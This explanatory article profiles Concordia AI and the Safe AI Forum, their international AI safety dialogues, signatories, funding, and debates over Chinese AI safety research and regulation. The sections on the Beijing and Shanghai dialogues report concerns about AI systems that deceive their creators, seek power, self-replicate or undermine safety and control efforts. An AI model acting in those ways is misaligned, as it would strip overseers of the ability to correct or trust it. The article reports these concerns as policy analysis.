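# Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum: organisers of AI safety dialogue between China and the West

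## The organisers and their case for unofficial dialogue, to October 2023

Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) are two non-governmental organisations that bring Chinese and Western experts together to discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence. These risks include people using AI to build a biological weapon, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. American and Chinese laboratories lead the world in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), but the two governments distrust each other. The organisers expect that scientists and policy specialists can agree on some of these dangers before their governments do, and that this agreement will influence companies and officials on both sides.

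Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise, a company with a public purpose, based in Beijing. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, once worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse described later holding a policy affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford, and advising OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Tse then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, write a set of ethics principles. Tse said the company was founded "around that time", which suggests 2019 or soon after.

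The company was first called Concordia Consulting. It had become Concordia AI by the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, which covers events up to mid-August 2023. A forum post that October, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, still used the old name. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) state in *The State of AI Safety in China* that no government or political group funds the company, and disclose consulting fees from firms in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

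SAIF is a US non-profit. Its main activity is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings of senior scientists and governance experts. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk started SAIF in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and it later became independent. The FAR.AI profile *Fynn Heide* lists research on Chinese technology policy at Sinolytics, Trivium China and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, followed by a post as research scholar at GovAI, where Tse also had ties. McGurk has a background in technology. His profile, *Conor McGurk*, lists work with a team of engineers at Meta and strategy consulting at Deloitte.

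Tse had made a public case for this kind of work well before 2023, in an article written with Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The charity's later guide, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, makes the economic case for it by treating safety from an AI catastrophe as a global public good. A country that slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit, so each country does too little, and countries that race each other may do even less. The charity estimated that in 2021 only about 100 people in the world worked full time on coordination between China and the West on AI.

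### Three tracks and the Pugwash precedent

Diplomats classify talks between rival states by who takes part. In Track I dialogue, officials negotiate for their governments. In Track II dialogue, outside experts take part, and they speak only for themselves, though they may have close contacts in government. Track 1.5 dialogue includes both groups, with officials attending in a private capacity. The unofficial tracks are attractive because participants can try out an idea without committing a state to it.

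The line between official and unofficial dialogue is less clear with China. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones. The Beijing Academy of AI, for instance, receives money from the central and municipal governments and has built frontier models. Guest, Aird and Heide don't treat these connections as a reason to exclude Chinese experts, and point out that Soviet scientists were in much the same position during the Cold War. But they expect the connections to limit what Chinese participants can say and to affect how others interpret it.

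The Soviet comparison comes from the Pugwash conferences, the precedent that supporters of AI dialogues cite most. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto that called on scientists from East and West to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty came to the first conference, held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The conferences continued through the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presents IDAIS as a similar exchange for AI. He says Pugwash influenced the conventions against chemical and biological weapons and three nuclear agreements: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels has ties to IDAIS himself, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted an IDAIS meeting in Venice.

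Historians credit Pugwash with less, though still with a good deal. According to a summary of a review of their work by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, they link the conferences above all to two treaties: the 1963 test ban, which outlawed all nuclear tests except those underground, and the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. People deeply involved in negotiating each treaty gave Pugwash direct credit. The review also suggests that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s, under Mikhail Gorbachev.

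The extent of that influence is hard to establish, partly because the conferences were private and the organisation's structure was complex, as Rubinson (2019) notes in *Pugwash literature review*. The negotiators' testimony is good evidence that ideas passed from Pugwash into official talks, but much weaker evidence that the treaties would have failed without them, since both governments had their own reasons to avoid a costly race in missile defence. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and that the 1963 test ban was the first example. Closed meetings do not easily meet that condition.

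The two cases also differ. Chinese scientists took little part in Pugwash, as Guest and colleagues concede. Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, whereas companies build most frontier AI, so a scientist who persuades a foreign ministry has persuaded only one of the parties that matter. Gardels recognises this but is hopeful. He argues that because money and security fears drive development, only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have a chance to correct the balance. The same facts also support a gloomier reading, that those scientists no longer control the technology.

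### From a closed room to a changed policy

The guide by Guest and colleagues, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published on 31 October 2023, is the fullest account of how a dialogue is supposed to reduce risk. A FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, gives the same date for the first IDAIS meeting, which Heide and McGurk had helped to develop before co-founding SAIF. The guide is therefore an organiser's case for holding dialogues, not an outside evaluation. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence was thin. They drew on three past events found through an unsystematic search, handbooks about Track II talks in violent conflicts, and their own experience, little of which involved safety dialogues.

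The plan depends heavily on who is invited. The paper calls for participants from at least American and Chinese institutions, most of them with technical training in AI and none of them speaking for a government. A good participant follows the rules of the meeting, will look beyond official positions, and has strong connections to the groups that the organisers hope to influence. The last two qualities can be hard to combine, because people who are free to depart from an official line are often not the people whom officials consult. The plan assumes that each country has enough experts with both. Inviting third countries makes the event look less like a contest between two powers, but it can easily favour the American side. Of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, India is the only one besides the US and China that is not a clear American ally.

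The guide advises participants to treat the event as a joint inquiry, not a negotiation. It says technical questions suit this because they more often have right answers, and people who have worked one out together may find it easier to discuss policy afterwards. Nobody may reveal who said what. If the talks stall, a smaller group with something in common can work on the problem separately. The guide gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who share a profession. An outside paper, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), makes a similar case, arguing that talks between scientists can make the subject less political.

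The guide also proposes discussing government licences for the most advanced training runs, safety tests before release, and registers of who owns large clusters of AI chips. It suggests using a dialogue to find out whether Chinese experts support measures such as outside audits of powerful models. A survey of 51 experts had found 98% support for such measures, but it seems to have reached only people in the West.

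All this assumes that a technical agreement will survive politics and, less obviously, translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Zhou, Ng and Tse note that the usual Chinese term for AI safety therefore also covers protecting AI systems from attack. Two delegations could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Guest and colleagues recommend shared glossaries, and think that writing one together would itself be useful cooperation.

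The authors expect ideas from the dialogues to spread mostly in private, when participants go home and talk to their own organisations. Participants can also issue a public statement, which creates common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried. This is meant to keep American and Chinese developers from both skipping safety measures because each expects the other to skip them. For that to work, decision-makers must take the experts' views as a guide to what the other country will do. A Chinese professor's signature shows that the professor is worried. Whether Washington can also learn something about the Chinese state from it depends on how close the professor is to that state, and professors who are closer to it can speak less freely.

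Dialogue might lead laboratories and governments to adopt safety measures on their own, because they understand the risks better. It might also become a "stepping stone" to deeper cooperation, such as a treaty or a global regulator. Persuasion could be enough for voluntary measures, but deeper cooperation requires governments to accept limits on a technology they regard as a source of power. They also need a way to check that a rival keeps to the same limits, which trust among scientists can't provide. According to 80,000 Hours, an individual in this field can have a large impact only if several conditions all hold. The person must be in the right place at the right time and have good judgement, the stakes must turn out to be high, and coordination must be possible but not bound to happen anyway. The charity judged that the median result would be little impact, but recommended the work because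 a rare success could have a very large effect.

### What a dialogue could make worse

Guest and colleagues name three ways a meeting could do harm. One is that arguments for safety can make participants keener for their own group to build powerful AI. Anyone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe is also claiming that it will be very powerful, and some listeners take away only the claim about power. Guest and colleagues had seen this happen repeatedly among researchers and policy people. They recommend that facilitators keep the discussion on safety and spend little time on military uses, which invite each side to think about winning.

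Colleagues or politicians at home may also see participants as consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission, and the people most concerned about safety would then lose influence. The administration of US President Lyndon Johnson kept its distance from the Pugwash conferences for fear of attacks that it was dealing with communist stooges. The conferences also lost credibility in America because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics thought friendly to communism. The guide advises organisers to find non-partisan funders, invite hawks as well as doves, include third countries, and make clear that all participants represent only themselves. SAIF's later funding broadly fits this advice. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for IDAIS of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Funding from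 a private Californian foundation is probably easier to defend in Washington than in Beijing.

The paper also lists the spread of dangerous capabilities as a risk, meaning that participants could leak know-how for building stronger AI. Such leaks could speed up frontier development, put advanced systems within reach of more reckless developers, and make laboratories unwilling to let their staff attend. The paper argues that the added risk is small, since researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it. It still recommends banning technical specifics, vetting participants and focusing on concepts. It also suggests leaving out people who work on frontier capabilities unless their presence is especially valuable, although they are the people best placed to change what a laboratory does.

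The authors only briefly address how dialogue could worsen distrust. They note that goodwill may suffer when a participant's employer acts against what the participant said in the dialogue, and they advise organisers to make the limits of everyone's influence clear from the start. They don't consider that the discussion itself might leave the two sides more suspicious, for instance if one delegation decides that the other was reciting a script.

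More seriously, the paper never discusses the possibility that a government or company might send people to a dialogue to look responsible, or to encourage a rival to slow down, while changing nothing at home. 80,000 Hours had come near this point when it warned that other interested actors could turn efforts at coordination to harmful ends. The omission matters because the public statement is supposed to reassure each country that the other will match its restraint. If that reassurance is false, the statement does more damage the more people believe it. Confidentiality makes the problem worse, since outsiders can't compare what people said in private with what they signed. The paper accepts that secrecy may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways", but concludes that the frankness is worth it for this kind of meeting.

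### Later statements of purpose

SAIF has since moved closer to the work of governments. It now offers research projects through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One MATS notice, *Safe AI Forum*, covers specific proposals for international agreements and ways to verify them. A second notice with the same title covers mutual recognition of safety tests between Chinese and Western institutions, standards for reporting AI incidents, and protocols for managing a crisis. This work partly answers the objection that trust alone can't support an agreement, because it supplies some of the mechanisms an agreement would need. It also makes success depend more on what states decide. Yawen Duan, the mentor for the second set of projects, previously worked at Concordia AI, so the two organisations share people as well as aims.

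Concordia AI's argument centres instead on whether China will act on AI risks. Kwan Yee Ng, then a senior manager there, said in the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that influential voices had framed AI as a zero-sum race and claimed that China was unlikely to act on the risks. The company tests that claim in its published research on China. Tse later argued more sharply in *Time* magazine, in an article excerpted in Concordia AI's *Op-Ed*, that Americans who say China ignores safety are using a false belief to excuse their own haste. The company also wants official talks. In November 2023 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* called discussions between the two governments crucial to any international consensus on frontier AI, and suggested that they cover which standards should be international and how much money should go to safety research.

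This route to influence can work without a closed meeting or a joint statement. If American policymakers race partly because they misjudge China, better information could change their minds directly. This approach assumes that ignorance is a real cause of the race rather than an excuse for it, and that readers in Washington will trust the source. GovAI's page *Brian Tse* lists him as an adviser to the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai with central government backing, and as an expert member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance. Those positions help to explain how Concordia AI gets its information, but sceptical readers will also notice them first.

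## The Safe AI Forum's five dialogues, October 2023 to April 2026

SAIF's first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. (Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, where the summit was held.) Four scientists convened it. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation, which arranges private discussions of public affairs, organised the event. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from Russell's research centre, CHAI,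 Heide handled the press from a FAR.AI address.

The participants agreed that "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance" was critical to prevent unacceptable risks to humanity. The statement showed that Chinese and Western scientists would sign a joint text just before a summit, but it gave governments little to act on, because almost any policy could count as coordinated action. IDAIS mentions no session with officials at Ditchley, though one signatory ran the AI division of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and another had headed the British government's Office for AI.

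### Red lines, and how to check them

The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, was about how to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) without a catastrophe. This time the participants proposed red lines against developing AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They compared the task to the Cold War effort to avoid nuclear war. Silicon UK quoted their warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

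On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it does not name them or mention any promise.

A red line is only useful if people can tell when someone has crossed it and have agreed what happens next. The third dialogue took up both problems. SAIF and the Berggruen Institute hosted it in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, with sessions on early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes and verification. The resulting statement describes AI safety as a "global public good", a field in which rival states should cooperate whatever else divides them. It has three main proposals:

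- Emergency preparedness: states would set up agreements and international bodies to coordinate their response to AI risks.
- Safety assurance: developers of advanced systems would have to give much fuller guarantees that their systems are safe.
- Verification: funders would pay for independent research into ways of checking what developers and states claim about safety.

AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, also mentions independent audits. The participants presented the text to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed it.

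The technology magazine Futurism welcomed the Venice proposals but found them "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might arise. It also noted that nobody had said whether the new international bodies would belong to the United Nations. The first complaint is a little unfair, since the Beijing statement had listed the dangers six months earlier. The second is harder to answer, because the scientists didn't say who would run such a body or pay for it, which governments would argue about first.

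SAIF held the next dialogue in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, in partnership with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The subject was deception by AI systems and the risk of their escaping human control. The scientists, who in Beijing had treated deception as something to prevent, wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, and gave examples. If the Beijing red line covers any system capable of deceiving its creators, developers had crossed it within sixteen months.

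The signatories responded by calling for global, verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also wanted mandatory safety evaluations, attempts by testers to break a system's safeguards, and monitoring before and after release. In the longer term, they wanted systems that are safe by design. As in Beijing, the scientists then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

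### London and the one-year warning

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. SAIF hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The full statement appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The title refers to preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society.

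In this statement, the signatories warned mainly about people outside government, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, using AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. They wrote that, on current trajectories, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would obtain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They added that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, but urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide. As evidence, they noted that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

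That year ends in April 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a similar joint warning about AI and hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*. According to Quartz (2026), the agencies expected advanced offensive capabilities to reach the general public within twelve months. Their warning makes the London one look well founded. It also means that Western governments could reach the same conclusion without the dialogue, which could mainly add the agreement of Chinese scientists.

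The recommendations are far more detailed than those of the earlier meetings. On cyberattacks, the signatories want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds. A model that reaches one would go through testing before release, and developers would delay its wide release if necessary. The signatories want a "legal compact" to support this, as well as voluntary promises. Developers would give trusted defenders early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and would check the identity of people using the most dangerous models. Governments would share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders.

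On biology, the signatories ask for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for graded oversight like the laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs. They also propose removing hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They concede that filtering would only slow the spread of such knowledge.

Agreement is easier when there is a common enemy, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals. But the call to delay risky releases would most affect companies that publish their models, as many leading Chinese companies do, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is out. The statement does not cover hacking by states, military AI or American controls on chip exports, the subjects on which the two governments most distrust each other. It mentions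 loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

The two versions also differ on what is at stake, which is "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. The mistake probably does no harm, because no recommendation depends on these figures. It is also much easier to spot than a disagreement over what *anquan* means.

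### Who signs

The signatory lists are the best public evidence of whom the dialogues reach. IDAIS has published them for the first four meetings. AIR's account of the London meeting names the four original convenors but does not include a signatory list.

| Meeting | Signatories | Chinese companies represented | Western AI companies represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | None | None |
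| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI, AsiaInfo | None |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | Zhipu AI | Anthropic |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | StepFun, RealAI | Anthropic |

Six people appear on all four lists. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield are participants, while Heide and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, come from the organisers' side. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, took part from the Beijing dialogue onwards. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua.

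The Beijing dialogue drew the most senior people from Chinese industry. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed there, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Neither signed again, though Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only Western signatory employed by a frontier company. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai as director of the Center for AI Safety, also advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot, so most of the leading companies have had no signatory to promote the statements internally.

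The Chinese signatories have closer ties to the state. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI signed in Beijing. In Shanghai the signatories included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Both also hold posts in the AI Industry Alliance, as does Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who signed for the first time in Shanghai. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees there, but he is not on the list of signatories, though two of the laboratory's researchers are.

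No serving American official has signed. The signatories most comparable to the CAICT staff are from elsewhere, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs a European committee on AI standards. IDAIS reports meetings with senior Chinese officials in two cities and none with officials it identifies as American. SAIF, an American non-profit, may well brief people in Washington privately, but on the public record it has given Western scientists access to the Chinese government without giving Chinese scientists similar access to the US government.

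### SAIF on its own

SAIF became a separate organisation between the Venice and Shanghai dialogues. FAR.AI had been its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. Some accounts date the separation to the second half of 2024, but SCAI's *Fynn Heide*, a conference biography from April 2025, still describes SAIF as FAR.AI's project. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), an announcement dated 1 May, explains most of the discrepancy. SAIF first obtained charitable status in the US, and the two teams then transferred its activities, finishing by the date of the announcement. The split therefore seems to have begun in 2024 and ended in spring 2025.

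The grant records fit this sequence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for donors concerned about threats to humanity's future, lists two in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A $580,000 grant for SAIF went through FAR.AI. A $500,000 grant for IDAIS went to SAIF's own legal entity, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute, which must therefore have existed by then. Some ties to FAR.AI remain, since Gleave sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

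Open Philanthropy is the largest known funder. It recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for SAIF's policy work, according to an undated notice from its partner foundation, Good Ventures. With the $450,000 from the Packard Foundation, the known grants add up to about $2.7 million. More than four-fifths of that comes from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long-standing supporters of work on extreme AI risk. None comes from a government or an AI company, which protects SAIF from the most obvious suspicion, that it serves one of them. But SAIF depends heavily on donors who already accept its view of the danger.

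By December 2025 SAIF had a team of nine, based in Britain and the US (Thomson, 2025, *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Events Associate*). It had no staff in China, so it relies on partners there. Heide is executive director. McGurk may have left or changed roles. He signed in Venice as managing director, and FAR.AI's profile *Conor McGurk* still gives him that title, but he is not among the Shanghai signatories, who include Heide and two SAIF researchers.

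Those two researchers are Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan. Siddiqui previously studied possible areas of cooperation between China and the West at GovAI, and is affiliated with the Oxford group that co-hosted the London dialogue, according to SCAI's *Saad Siddiqui* (2025). Duan had interned at Google DeepMind and GovAI, where she worked on ways to measure the social impact of frontier models, as *Isabella Duan* records. Besides researching international agreements and verification, SAIF advises other non-profits and runs workshops. It also has working groups, according to Harsimran's *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist*, and study tours, according to Thomson. This quieter work may matter as much as the large meetings, which have taken place four to eleven months apart.

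### Objections to the format

The lists raise the question of whether these are meetings of people who already agree, though no prominent critic has pressed it. In May 2024 the University of Oxford (2024) announced a joint paper by 25 experts who called for much stronger action on AI risks. At least seven of them, including Hinton, Yao, Hadfield and Xue Lan, have signed an IDAIS statement. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed assessment, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also names Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. These people had ways other than IDAIS to find one another and publish a common view.

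The organisers can reply that the statements are meant to reassure each country about the other, not to convert anyone, and that people who agree are the right signatories for that. This is a fair answer, but reassurance is less convincing when the same people keep giving it. Of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement, and several of the 11 newcomers, such as Hendrycks and Tse, already worked on AI safety. The two CAICT officials and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, were more significant additions because they came from institutions that would have to carry out the proposals.

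The statements also bind no one. When Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines, Zhipu took on no duty to observe them, and no outsider gained a right to check whether it did. The London signatories argued that voluntary commitments by developers are not enough. The usual defence of unofficial talks is that people like Fu Ying or a CAICT researcher could hardly sign a text that committed the Chinese state, but officials can still use the proposals later. That becomes easier as the statements grow more detailed, since a ministry can do more with a testing threshold than with a call for coordination. Whether any ministry has done so has to be judged from the history of the official talks.

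The organisers' own side has conceded the objection about secrecy more openly than any other, in the guide by Guest, Aird and Heide. Outsiders cannot tell whether a statement reflects views that changed during the dialogue or a draft that everyone could have signed beforehand. They also cannot judge how significant the Chinese officials' enthusiasm in Beijing was, because IDAIS is the only source for it. Experience elsewhere offers a partial defence. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in another Track II dialogue on AI and national security to discuss why sustained contact matters even between rivals. If the benefit builds up over years of acquaintance, statements are a poor measure of it.

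But that defence would also apply to a dialogue that achieved nothing. SAIF could weaken the objection without revealing who said what. It could publish the ministries and ranks of the officials it meets, the points participants could not agree on, and, a year after each statement, a review of which institutions had acted on it.

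## Concordia AI's reports and meetings, 2023 to 2026

Concordia AI relies less than SAIF on private meetings and more on published research, which outsiders can check. Its main English publication is *The State of AI Safety in China*, with editions in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The first edition was about 160 pages long. Its executive summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, says that China's choices about AI have global effects but that people abroad know little about Chinese thinking on safety. Tse gave the report to other guests at the British summit in November 2023. The company later briefed over a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute.

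The second edition covers technical research, Chinese and international governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion. It leaves out military AI and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model from theft. It translates *anquan* as "safety/security" where a Chinese document uses the word ambiguously.

The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* reported mixed findings. Zhou, Ng and Tse found it encouraging that China had signed the British summit's declaration, co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI and agreed to talks with Washington. Within China, they found national leaders promoting faster development and stronger safety together, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months. A national standard from February 2024 required developers to check at least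 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of those samples had to pass. It also listed deception and self-replication as long-term risks but set no concrete measures against them.

The authors also noted that DeepSeek had named alignment with human values as its ultimate goal, but that its technical paper discussed no tests of alignment against a safety benchmark. They added that nobody outside Ant Group could verify its claim that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics.

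### Counting safety papers

Tse's public argument now includes this research's count of frontier AI safety papers by Chinese researchers. For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It counted work on large models and on AI for scientific research, and excluded work on smaller models even if it was relevant to safety. By this count, output averaged 6 papers a month for seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six.

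EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports two later figures from the July 2026 edition, about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. These appear to be totals for single months, which a conference deadline can inflate, while the first figure is a six-month average. Comparing the three figures shows output almost quadrupling in two years, but this may overstate the growth. EconoTimes does not give the counting rule for the later figures.

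Paper counts from different years would be hard to compare even if the definition of a frontier model stayed the same. In 2024 the authors classed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models and GPT-3 as below the frontier. Almost every language model that researchers now study would meet that standard, so keeping it means counting more papers each year, while raising it makes the new counts inconsistent with the old ones. The growth is probably real, because only a very large change of definition could explain all of it, but its size is uncertain.

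Concordia AI's report listed 13 leading research groups in 2023 and 11 in 2024, although more researchers were working on safety. The 2024 edition had a stricter rule, requiring each group to have at least one senior author with three frontier safety papers in a year, which removed five groups. It also merged two groups and added four. The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities.

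"Chinese" and "safety" are both broad terms here. The leading groups in 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant work came from researchers in the US. The safety categories included watermarking and detecting faked images, as well as tests for power-seeking. One highlighted benchmark, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested models partly for Chinese values such as harmony.

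A count of papers also gives equal weight to careful and trivial experiments. Concordia AI tried to judge quality by senior authors' prizes and citation rankings, but called these "incomplete and lagging metrics". The count doesn't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research is rising, since the whole field has grown.

University papers reveal little about what companies do before they release a model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine models had results available by launch. Companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the summary gives no American figure for comparison. Still,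 so little disclosure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a growing research literature has changed industry practice.

### The argument in *Time*

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes the reasoning that Concordia AI faces: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't slow down. He adds that many people who reason this way admit they are not experts on China.

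Tse had attacked a version of this argument in *Time* the year before, in an article excerpted in Concordia AI's *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*. In that version, China does not care about safety, so any American restraint would hand the lead to a reckless rival. Tse replied that the premise is false. President Xi Jinping had led a Politburo study session that warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI. China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before generative AI products went on sale, and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined, and its output of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year. Tse concluded that Washington was missing a chance to talk.

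This is a good answer to the claim that China is indifferent to safety, but a weaker one to the claim that China won't slow down. Tse quotes Ding Xuexiang, a senior Chinese leader, who compared safety to the brakes of a car and said that without working brakes, "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence." Ding was describing safety as a way to go fast. A government can sincerely want safety and still refuse to slow down, and Thompson's third step depends only on that refusal.

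Tse's argument undermines the idea that an American lead is valuable because Chinese developers would be reckless if they led. If Chinese developers are about as careful as American ones, racing adds danger without providing much protection. Whether they are that careful depends on what Chinese officials and companies mean by safety.

### What "AI safety" means in China

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western experts were seeing agreement where there was little. Colville criticised Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville did not discuss Concordia AI.

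Part of their evidence was a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed in December 2024. The companies promised to test new models, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Colville compared the pledge with standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued three months later. Ten of the 17 companies had helped to write those standards.

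The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity. Some of the risks would be familiar to a Western safety team. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. To launch a model legally in China, a company must satisfy the regulator on these points.

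Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some but added official initiatives. Colville asked only a handful of questions, but the answers fit the written rules. A developer can censor its model and also test whether it helps people make weapons, so the answers do not show that these companies neglect catastrophic risks.

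The objection most weakens Tse's regulatory evidence. The assessments before release and the removal of thousands of products are part of a system that puts political control first. The rapid issue of new standards is ambiguous evidence too. In *AI Safety in China #21*, Concordia AI described China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, as focused on current harms rather than frontier risks. Tse's opening case in *Time* counted new standards as a sign of seriousness without that qualification. The emergency plan is better evidence because it groups AI with other causes of sudden disaster. The objection also applies less to the research papers, most of which are not about censorship.

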